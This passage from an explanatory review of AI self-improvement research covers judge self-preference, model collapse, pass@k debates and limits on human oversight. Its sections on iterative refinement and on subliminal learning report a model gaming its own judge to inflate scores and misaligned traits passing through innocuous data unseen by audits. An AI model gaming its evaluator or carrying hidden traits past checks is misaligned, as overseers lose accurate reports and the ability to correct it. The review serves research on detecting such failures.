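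The two studies from 2026 measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues have the same model judge different answers. In their medical study, Ansari and colleagues instead compare a model's ranking of its own answer with the rankings other models give that answer. A model that ranks thorough answers highly will probably also write thorough answers. The second method counts this as self-preference even if the model would rank a rival's thorough answer just as highly. The medical study also cannot show whether a model or its rivals ranked an answer more accurately, because the physicians' review is incomplete.

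For self-improvement, the shared taste matters more than favouritism towards an author. The same model writes every candidate in a self-rewarding loop, so an equal bonus for all its own text would not change the ranking of the candidates. A preference for particular features of that text, or an inability to tell that an answer is wrong, can still change it. So although Roytburg and colleagues found much less narcissism in models than had been claimed, their findings don't make models safer to use as their own judges. Favouritism towards the author matters more when the loop compares the model's answers with human or teacher answers, or when the same model also evaluates the final result.

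Two remedies have some support. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports less self-preference after the answers were rewritten in a common style. Chen and colleagues found that models favoured their own wrong answers less if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning against their control, the results were inconsistent, and the reasoning made some Qwen models more biased.

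### Rising scores in repeated refinement

A model can also exploit its own judge without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model edit college application essays over five rounds. The model scored each essay out of ten and suggested changes in one role, and rewrote the essay in the other. People wrote the 23 original essays and the scoring guide. Three of the 23 people hired for the study, all with a background in the humanities, also scored each version using the same guide, without seeing the earlier versions.

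With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores started close to the human scores and then rose well above them. The human scores stopped improving and fell in the last round, except for grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising towards the end.

In one sample, a student's story about leading a choral speaking team ends with a joke about finishing in the top three. The judge's feedback is that the story needs deeper reflection, so the model follows the joke with a passage about trust, inspiration and leadership. The judge raises the score for depth from 7 to 9. After feedback in a later round that the story needs more reflection, the model adds several sentences that make much the same point.

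Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge misread the scoring guide in the same way because they are the same model. But GPT-3.5, with the same weights, stayed close to the human scores when it judged each essay in a fresh conversation. The gap between its scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. The shared conversation must therefore have contributed too. Perhaps a judge is more likely to rate an essay as improved when the conversation shows that its advice was followed. The researchers never used a different model as the judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared weights from that of using any language model as the judge.

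Judging in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution for this kind of refinement. It's unlikely to be enough when a model trains on its own scores, because training can adapt the generator to whatever the judge rewards even if the two never share a conversation.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

The failures so far leave signs in the text that a careful reader might notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no apparent connection with it. The experiment works like this:

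1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A program removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, learns to reproduce the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student becomes more likely to choose owls. It does so over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for a comparison model, according to *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, a summary of the *Nature* version by the aggregator Particle.news. The peer-reviewed paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also reports that broadly misaligned behaviour transfers.

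The effect Cloud and colleagues describe occurs only if the teacher and student share a base model, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to that model's weights rather than a general message about owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that later work found that an instruction such as "you love owls" acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations. The student learns a similar vector because this helps it reproduce the teacher's numbers.

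Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The trait transferred only when the add-on was of intermediate size, and it did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

The transfer also depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After one student was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, the rate was 50.4% with the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) used in training and 12.9% without it. The researchers found no transfer with Llama 3.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation applies to the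 GPT models, in which the effect had been reliable.

Self-improvement nearly always meets the condition of a shared base model. But a model can't acquire a trait it already has, so the experiment applies most directly when the model that writes the data differs from the one that learns from it. This happens in STaR, where each round trains the original model on text from the latest version. It also happens in Constitutional AI, which deletes the model's instructions before training, as the owl experiment does. Besides the requested behaviour, the data might carry other effects of those instructions that nobody can see in the text. No study covered here tested either method for such effects. The traits tested so far have mostly been simple, which the researchers list as a limitation, according to Nature Asia.

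### Model collapse

Model collapse is a loss of variety, and eventually of quality, in a series of models that each learn from the previous one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and so on. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the output barely resembled the original text. When they kept 10% of the human text in each round, the loss was minor.

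Their main result therefore concerns generated data that replaces human data, with nobody selecting the better examples. Suppose 1% of answers to a question take an unusual but valid approach, and the next model learns from 100 sampled answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them take that approach, which would leave the next model no example to learn it from. Larger samples slow this loss, but the risk recurs in later rounds.

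Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the human data and all earlier generated data, and added each new batch to them. This avoided collapse in their experiments with models of text, images and molecules. They also proved the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the error after $n$ rounds is at most proportional to

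$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The terms shrink because the batch added in round $n$ makes up only $1/n$ of the data. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its first-round value if each batch replaces the last, and at most 1.64 times if the batches accumulate. This bound limits the damage but doesn't show that the generated data will make a model better.

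In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse in a mathematical task and in news summarisation. But filtering also introduces the judge's preferences. If a judge accepts an unusual approach half as often as the usual one, the unusual approach's share falls from 1% to about 0.5% after one round and 0.03% after five, however large the samples are. This is useful if the unusual answers are wrong, but if the judge rejects them more often only because they are unfamiliar, the loop loses good answers that a random sample of the same size would have kept.

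Most of the methods covered so far differ from the original collapse experiment because they filter their data, run for only a few rounds, or restart from the same model each time. The single repeated answer under majority voting also had a different cause, since training rewarded it directly.

### Less human sight of the data

An answer key can expose a model's arithmetic errors, but there may be no such check for a flaw in its values. For example, an assistant might tend to agree with users when it should correct them. If it also rates agreeable answers as helpful when it acts as the judge, training makes those answers more common. The scores rise, and nothing inside the loop indicates a problem. Panickssery and colleagues warned that a reward model that favours similar models would weaken oversight in this way, and that training on its feedback could amplify the bias.

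Human labelling also gives people a reason to read the model's answers. Yang and colleagues describe a future in which people only start the system and the model does the rest. Checking all the harmlessness labels that an AI model supplied for Constitutional AI would take one person about 3,000 hours, at one comparison a minute.

Written principles arguably compensate for some of this because they make the standard for judging answers easier to oversee than human labels do. Anyone can take a few minutes to read the 16 principles Constitutional AI uses to compare answers, object to one and propose a better wording. The standard behind thousands of human labels isn't written down, and in the case of Anthropic's earlier, evasive assistant it became obvious only from the assistant's behaviour.

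However, a principle only records what people asked for, and the labels depend on how the model applies it. Constitutional AI's over-trained models became preachy, though their principles never called for preaching. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues removed the five written criteria and had the judges rank the answers to 100 questions by overall quality. The judges ordered 91.5% of the pairs the same way as before, and self-preference hardly changed. The criteria were general, such as accuracy and completeness, and capable judges may apply them anyway. More specific principles might constrain judges better. But a judge doesn't necessarily follow principles because they are in its prompt, so people have to check a sample of its verdicts against them.

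### Checks from outside the loop

Human labels kept out of training are the most direct check. Shafayat and colleagues used a small labelled set to find when accuracy peaked. Its accuracy estimates have a standard error of up to 3.8 percentage points, so they are precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline of a point or two. Using a hidden answer key, Zhou likewise found that most of the answers a judge approved were wrong. Values have no answer key, so people have to label the held-out answers themselves, and the check is only as good as their judgement.

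Using a different model as judge removes mistakes peculiar to one model, but not those that models share. Zhou's mixed panel still approved more than half of the wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from several families, but didn't test whether such panels agree better with physicians. The survey by Silva and colleagues cites one study in which several judges working together improved on single-judge baselines by 8%, and another in which combining judgements left bias at about the level of a single judge. The choice of judge may matter more than the number of judges. Chen and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how well a model did a task and how well it judged answers to it, so a substitute judge that can't do the task is unlikely to help much.

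Audits, in which people read a sample of the data, can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the flaws that Bailey and colleagues found in their system's invented theorems. The chance of finding a flaw depends on how common it is. If it affects a share $p$ of the examples, a random sample of $n$ includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A reader who checks 200 random examples has an 87% chance of seeing a flaw that affects one example in 100, and an 18% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. The reader also has to recognise the flaw.

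Audits of the data can't reliably detect subliminal traits, because each list of numbers looks harmless. People have to test the trained model instead, and a trait that depends on a particular prompt may not appear in those tests. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies such traits from the changes that LoRA training made to the student's weights, without access to the training data. The method requires the weights, so outside auditors could use it only on open models or with the developer's cooperation.

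## Whether self-improvement goes beyond human data

Outside checks can keep a self-improving model from drifting, but they leave open how far it can get from the human text it started with. Saying that a model goes "beyond human data" can mean three different things:

1. It needs fewer human labels.
2. It solves problems that its starting version couldn't solve in many attempts.
3. It outperforms the people whose writing and labels it learned from.

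There is strong evidence that self-improvement can reduce the need for human labels. An AI model supplied all the harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI, and Absolute Zero trained on almost no human-written problems. But needing fewer labels doesn't make a model better than one trained on human data. Starting from the same model, Absolute Zero did slightly worse than training on a large set of human-curated problems.

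A model can also outperform people without any self-improvement. Suppose five people each answer 70% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right about 84% of the time. A model trained on text by all five could learn the majority answer and be right more often than any of them.

### What went into each method

Every method in the table also relied on pretraining text, nearly all of which people wrote.

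| Method | People supplied | The environment supplied | The model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 32 principles, worked examples, 42,496 red-team prompts, helpfulness prompts and labels | Nothing | More prompts, answers, critiques, revisions, harmlessness labels |
| STaR | Questions, answer key, about ten worked examples | Nothing | Reasoning |
| Self-Refine | Tasks, prompts, worked examples | Nothing | Drafts, feedback, rewrites |
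| SCoRe | Problems, answer keys, unit tests | Test results, for code | First and second attempts |
| Self-Debugging | Tasks, worked examples, some unit tests | Results of running code | Programs, explanations, repairs |
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks with answers, filters | Nothing | About 52,000 instructions, with answers |
| Absolute Zero | Three task types, validity checks, one trivial example | Correct outputs, from Python | Programs, inputs, solutions |
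| Self-play in Lean | 3,323 target problems, instructions for the Guide | Proof checks | New theorems, proofs, relevance scores |
| R-Zero | Choice of mathematics, question format, filters | Nothing | Questions, answers, votes |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | 3,200 instructions with answers, rankings that filtered 1,630 examples of judging | Nothing | Answers, scores |
| Self-Rewarded Training | Problems without answers | Nothing | Answers, votes |

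The table leaves out help from other models, such as Claude 2's part in Self-Rewarding Language Models.

In seven of the eleven methods, the environment supplied nothing, so any improvement had to come from what people contributed or what the starting model already had.

### The argument that nothing new can come out

Sceptics have a simple argument for why a model can't get far by training on its own output:

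1. All of the model's information about the world came from its training data.
2. Processing data can't add information to it.
3. Self-training only processes what the model already has, so it can only rearrange it.

Information theory has a precise version of the second premise, called the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the facts of interest, such as the right answers to a set of problems. Let $D$ be the training data, $M_0$ the model trained on it, and $M_1$ the same model after training on its own output. If each step uses only the result of the step before, plus random numbers unrelated to $X$, then

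$$I(X;M_1) \le I(X;M_0) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Training can lose information, as in model collapse, but it can't gain any.

The second premise is therefore true, and it applies to R-Zero and to majority voting as long as the loop is closed. It's easy to open the loop by accident, for instance by using true answers to decide when to stop training.

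The conclusion still doesn't follow, because mutual information treats a fact as known if someone could work it out from the data given unlimited time. For example, the number 2,021,027 is the product of two primes, and it fully determines both. Being told that they are 1,009 and 2,003 therefore adds zero bits, but it saves a long search. A model that can multiply could try many candidates, recognise the pair that works, and train on the result. It would then be able to give the factors at once, even though it had gained no information about them in this sense.

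The argument does hold for facts that the data neither states nor implies. For example, a model cannot work out the score of a basketball game it never read about, however long it reasons.

### What executors and proof checkers add

When a method runs code or checks proofs, the loop is no longer closed. If $E$ stands for the results that come back, the bound becomes

$$I(X;M_1) \le I(X;M_0) + I(X;E \mid M_0)$$

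The last term is the information about $X$ that the results add to what the model already contained. Suppose a quarter of a model's programs for some task are correct and the model can't distinguish them from the incorrect ones. A reliable test of one program then provides 0.81 bits of information about whether it is correct. If 99% of the programs are correct, the same test provides only 0.08 bits. It provides none if the programs are all correct or all wrong. In both cases, Absolute Zero's proposer also earns no reward.

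Running a program can give a language model new information, because models often predict a program's output wrongly. A strict sceptic could object that the output follows from the rules of Python, which pretraining text describes, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules would learn nothing from running the program. The same objection applies to checking a proof in Lean. But by that standard, a textbook that lists a few axioms already contains every theorem that follows from them.

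However, the executor can only test the programs that the model writes. If the model never writes a correct program for a task, it learns only that each attempt failed.

### The comparison with Go

Self-play has already produced board-game programs stronger than any human player. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, did the same for chess and shogi.

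Go provides a good answer to the information argument. Its rules take up about a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. By the data-processing inequality, AlphaGo Zero can't contain more information about good play than that page does, yet it plays at a superhuman level. So an upper limit on information doesn't rule out superhuman skill.

Go is a weaker guide to what language models can do, because its rules score every finished game exactly, even one beyond human skill. The reward therefore stays accurate as the program gets better. Most language tasks have no such scorer. If a model's advice on a dispute with a landlord became better than any lawyer's, neither the model's own judgement nor a lawyer's would reliably detect the improvement.

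AlphaGo Zero also looked ahead from each position before choosing a move, then trained its network to imitate the choice. This resembles training a language model on its best samples, but as AlphaGo Zero's network improved, so did its search, which kept producing better moves to imitate. A language model's gain from filtering its own answers, by contrast, tends to fade within a few rounds.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model has far more possible outputs than Go has moves. Random exploration would almost never produce a sensible answer, so training has to start from a pretrained model. Pretraining lets the model produce answers that earn rewards, but it also keeps most attempts close to what people have already written.

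Formal mathematics comes closest to Go, since Lean can check a proof that no person could have found. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) cites AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combined a pretrained language model with Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The comparison is incomplete because the aim in Go is always to win, whereas Lean's check doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving.

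### Base models with many attempts

One can test whether training lets a model solve new problems by giving its starting version many attempts at the same problems. Yue and colleagues did this for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on correct answers or unit tests rather than the model's own judgement. But if exact rewards can't take a model past its starting version, its own less reliable judgement probably can't either.

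The main finding was that trained models do better with one or a few attempts, but base models overtake them when both get many. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

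By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely to be right on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than before. Most of this loss came after the first 150 steps. Those steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8, while the next 300 raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their starting versions. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a trained Qwen model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, another trained model solved 20, and its starting version solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

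Reduced variety partly explains why the trained model falls behind its base model at large k. Training makes some answers much more likely, and rare correct ones can disappear. But when Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model, it still fell behind. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model however many attempts both got. Solutions from a stronger model can introduce methods that the student rarely or never produces by itself.

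### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning) that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do if the training lasts long enough. They held that base models match trained ones mainly in areas where the base models are already strong, such as mathematics. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks and took several measures to keep its answers varied.

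Four of ProRL's authors then took part in a larger test of its models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave the trained model and its starting version the same number of attempts at 3,404 questions, usually at least 1,024 and often several thousand. These are the results for the second version of ProRL's model:

| Who solved the question at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
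| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The trained model lost the ability to solve between three and four questions for every new one it could solve. Of the 48 new ones, 39 were outside mathematics, which supports ProRL's claim about where training helps most. On three kinds of puzzle, the original model stayed ahead of the trained model up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried.

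On hard graph-colouring problems, the trained model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

Larger models, with 14 billion parameters, lost much less but also gained little. One of them gained eight questions and lost 23. The starting model in the ProRL comparison had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 by distillation, and reinforcement learning might have had more to add if it had started from a plain pretrained model.

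### Absolute Zero against its base model

Chae and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on Absolute Zero, using the Qwen2.5 coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play raised scores on programming and competition mathematics when the models had few attempts. With many attempts, the base models did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is evidence against the strongest reading of Absolute Zero's results, that the model taught itself to solve problems it previously could not. Its training may have narrowed the range of problems it could solve less than ordinary reinforcement learning usually does, and Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of self-written problems helped. They tested only two models.

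They also prove that self-play can't teach a model to produce answers that its base model could never produce. This kind of training only changes the probabilities of answers the model has sampled, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. The proof is correct but has little bearing on real models. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible token some probability, however tiny, so no answer starts at exactly zero.

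A second version of the proof shows that the total probability of very unlikely answers can grow by no more than a fixed factor in one training step. This rules out a sudden jump to new answers but still allows a gradual shift towards them, because the growth compounds. If the limit were 10% growth per step, the total probability could increase by a factor of almost 200 million over 200 steps.

### Many small improvements

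A gradual route to new problems could work like this. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$$

or about once in 400 attempts. Training on single steps raises the rate for each to 70%, and the model now solves the problem about 17% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use this example to argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities just by strengthening old ones.

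They tested the idea on four invented systems of algebra, which couldn't have appeared in the models' pretraining data. The models trained only on problems with one operation, and the tests had two to five. Some problems went from no successes in 128 attempts to a success rate of at least one in eight. A model's success rate on long problems correlated closely with how reliably it performed the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models got worse at some problems, because training raises the average score and can lower the success rate on a few problems in the process.

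Whether the five-step example involves a new ability depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. It has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues, it already had the ability. This argument is weaker for longer problems. At 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raised its accuracy on each step to 90%, it would succeed 12% of the time. The problem would become solvable in practice, even though training only strengthened what the model could already do.

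The experiment used exact answers as rewards, so it shows what a model can build from reliable feedback on small steps. If the reward were the model's own judgement, training would worsen any step that the model consistently gets wrong but believes is right.

### Problems the model never solves

Single steps are easier to learn because the model sometimes gets them right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a problem that it always fails teaches it nothing. In GRPO, the size of the update for answer $i$ depends on its advantage,

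$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the problem, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt has a large positive advantage. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The hardest problems therefore drop out of training, although they are the ones the model would have to learn in order to extend its reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar point, that without exploration from outside, training mainly reweights solutions the model already samples.

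Cai and colleagues overcame this with a little help from a stronger model. They gave each model 256 attempts at its training problems and picked ten that it solved only after many tries and ten that it didn't solve at all. The stronger model wrote solutions to these 20, and the original model trained on them before reinforcement learning resumed. The researchers did this three times with each of five models. On average, the share of test problems the models could solve in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

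The model gained this extra reach with solutions from a teacher, so this isn't self-improvement. But a few dozen worked solutions are far fewer than distillation normally uses. A model may need only occasional outside help to keep learning from its own attempts.

### How to read pass@k

The dispute depends heavily on pass@k, which can show that a model is able to produce a right answer but not that it is unable to. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, using the standard 95% confidence limit of roughly $3/k$.

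Lucky guesses are a bigger problem at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of the problems, and in 8,192 attempts on nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues report that, with 8,192 attempts, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems and the trained model 83.3%, a difference of three problems. A model with more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly, so this difference is poor evidence that the starting model reasons better.

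To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that looked guessable and read the base model's solutions to the hardest remaining problems. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder because a solution has to pass every test.

Total scores can also hide changes in which questions a model solves. On one part of LiveBench, a general benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that a model solved 12 questions before training and 12 after, but only 10 of them were the same.

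A high pass@k has little practical value without a checker to pick out the right answer. Reinforcement learning can turn a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts into one that people can use, even if the trained model solves nothing that the original could not already solve with enough attempts.

### Logic puzzles with and without labels

The pass@k studies described so far trained models with exact rewards. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how close a model can get to the performance of that training without exact rewards. They used puzzles in which the model has to work out from what each person says who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers, so a puzzle with three people has 8 and a puzzle with eight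 people has 256.

The model wrote several answers to each puzzle, judged each one several times, and trained with DPO on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. In some versions it also revised its answers or trained for several rounds. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with true solutions in place of the model's judgement. These are the scores for Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters:

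| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Three rounds with its own judgement, on small puzzles | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own judgement, on small and then medium puzzles | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| The same, with true solutions for the medium puzzles | 80.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 53.3% |

Without labels, the model improved on puzzles of every size. Its score doubled on the largest puzzles, which it never trained on, but it still got about four in five of them wrong. One round of training with true solutions added another nine points. In another run, the score on the largest puzzles reached 30.2% after a final round with true solutions to puzzles of only two or three people, so better labels on easy problems also improved performance on hard ones.

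By revising its answers and training on the successful revisions, Gemma with 12 billion parameters reached 52.8%, almost matching the 53.6% it reached after one round of training with true solutions. With 1 billion parameters, the best result without labels was an improvement from 7.8% to 8.4%. A model apparently has to be fairly good at a task before its own judgement is worth training on. The largest model tested with this method had 12 billion parameters, so the trend could continue or level off in larger models.

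Qi and colleagues found that pass@32 hardly changed while pass@1 rose, and concluded that the training was mainly sharpening. The evidence for this is weaker on the small puzzles, because 32 random guesses at a three-person puzzle would include the right answer about 99% of the time, which left pass@32 almost no room to rise. The test is more informative for eight-person puzzles, where the chance is about 12%.

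The gains were also much smaller outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 general reasoning prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on competition mathematics and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Many of those prompts had no answer that a program could check, and a plausible but flawed argument is harder to catch than a contradiction in a knights-and-knaves puzzle.

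### What new results in mathematics and code can establish

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, mostly with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to frontier laboratories, which train much larger models for longer.

Suppose a laboratory publishes new theorems by a model it hasn't released, with proofs in Lean. A proof that passes Lean's checks is far better evidence than a benchmark score, because Lean verifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, and nobody has to trust the model or a human referee on that point. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that nobody had proved the theorem before. If both are true, the model has produced something that wasn't in its human data, at least not in usable form, and for those theorems it has gone beyond what the people it learned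 from had achieved.

This doesn't show whether the model can solve problems that its base version couldn't. Outside researchers can't sample from an unreleased model, let alone give its base version 10,000 attempts at the same theorems. With Lean to pick out the successes, a less capable model might have found some of the same proofs after a great many attempts.

Results in code are harder to interpret as evidence that models go beyond people. In the 2026 study by Chen, Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 repaired most of the SWE-bench bugs, but people had already fixed every one of them and had written the tests used to judge the repairs. Such a benchmark can show that a model saves programmers time, but showing that it surpasses them would require problems no programmer has solved and a way to check solutions, such as measuring how fast a program runs.

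Even a clear case of superhuman mathematics wouldn't show that self-evaluation produced it. The model could have learned from human proofs, answer keys, proof checks in Lean, a stronger model or its own judgements, and we can't tell from a finished proof which of these mattered most. DeepSeekMath-V2 is more informative because DeepSeek disclosed that its training rewarded self-checking. But a verifier also scored the proofs, so we can't tell from a high score how much the self-checking contributed.

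To show that self-evaluation helped, a laboratory would have to disclose where the training rewards came from and train a second copy of the model without the rewards based on the model's own judgement. If the first copy then proved theorems that the second couldn't, with the same number of attempts and the same access to Lean, the difference would be due to self-evaluation.
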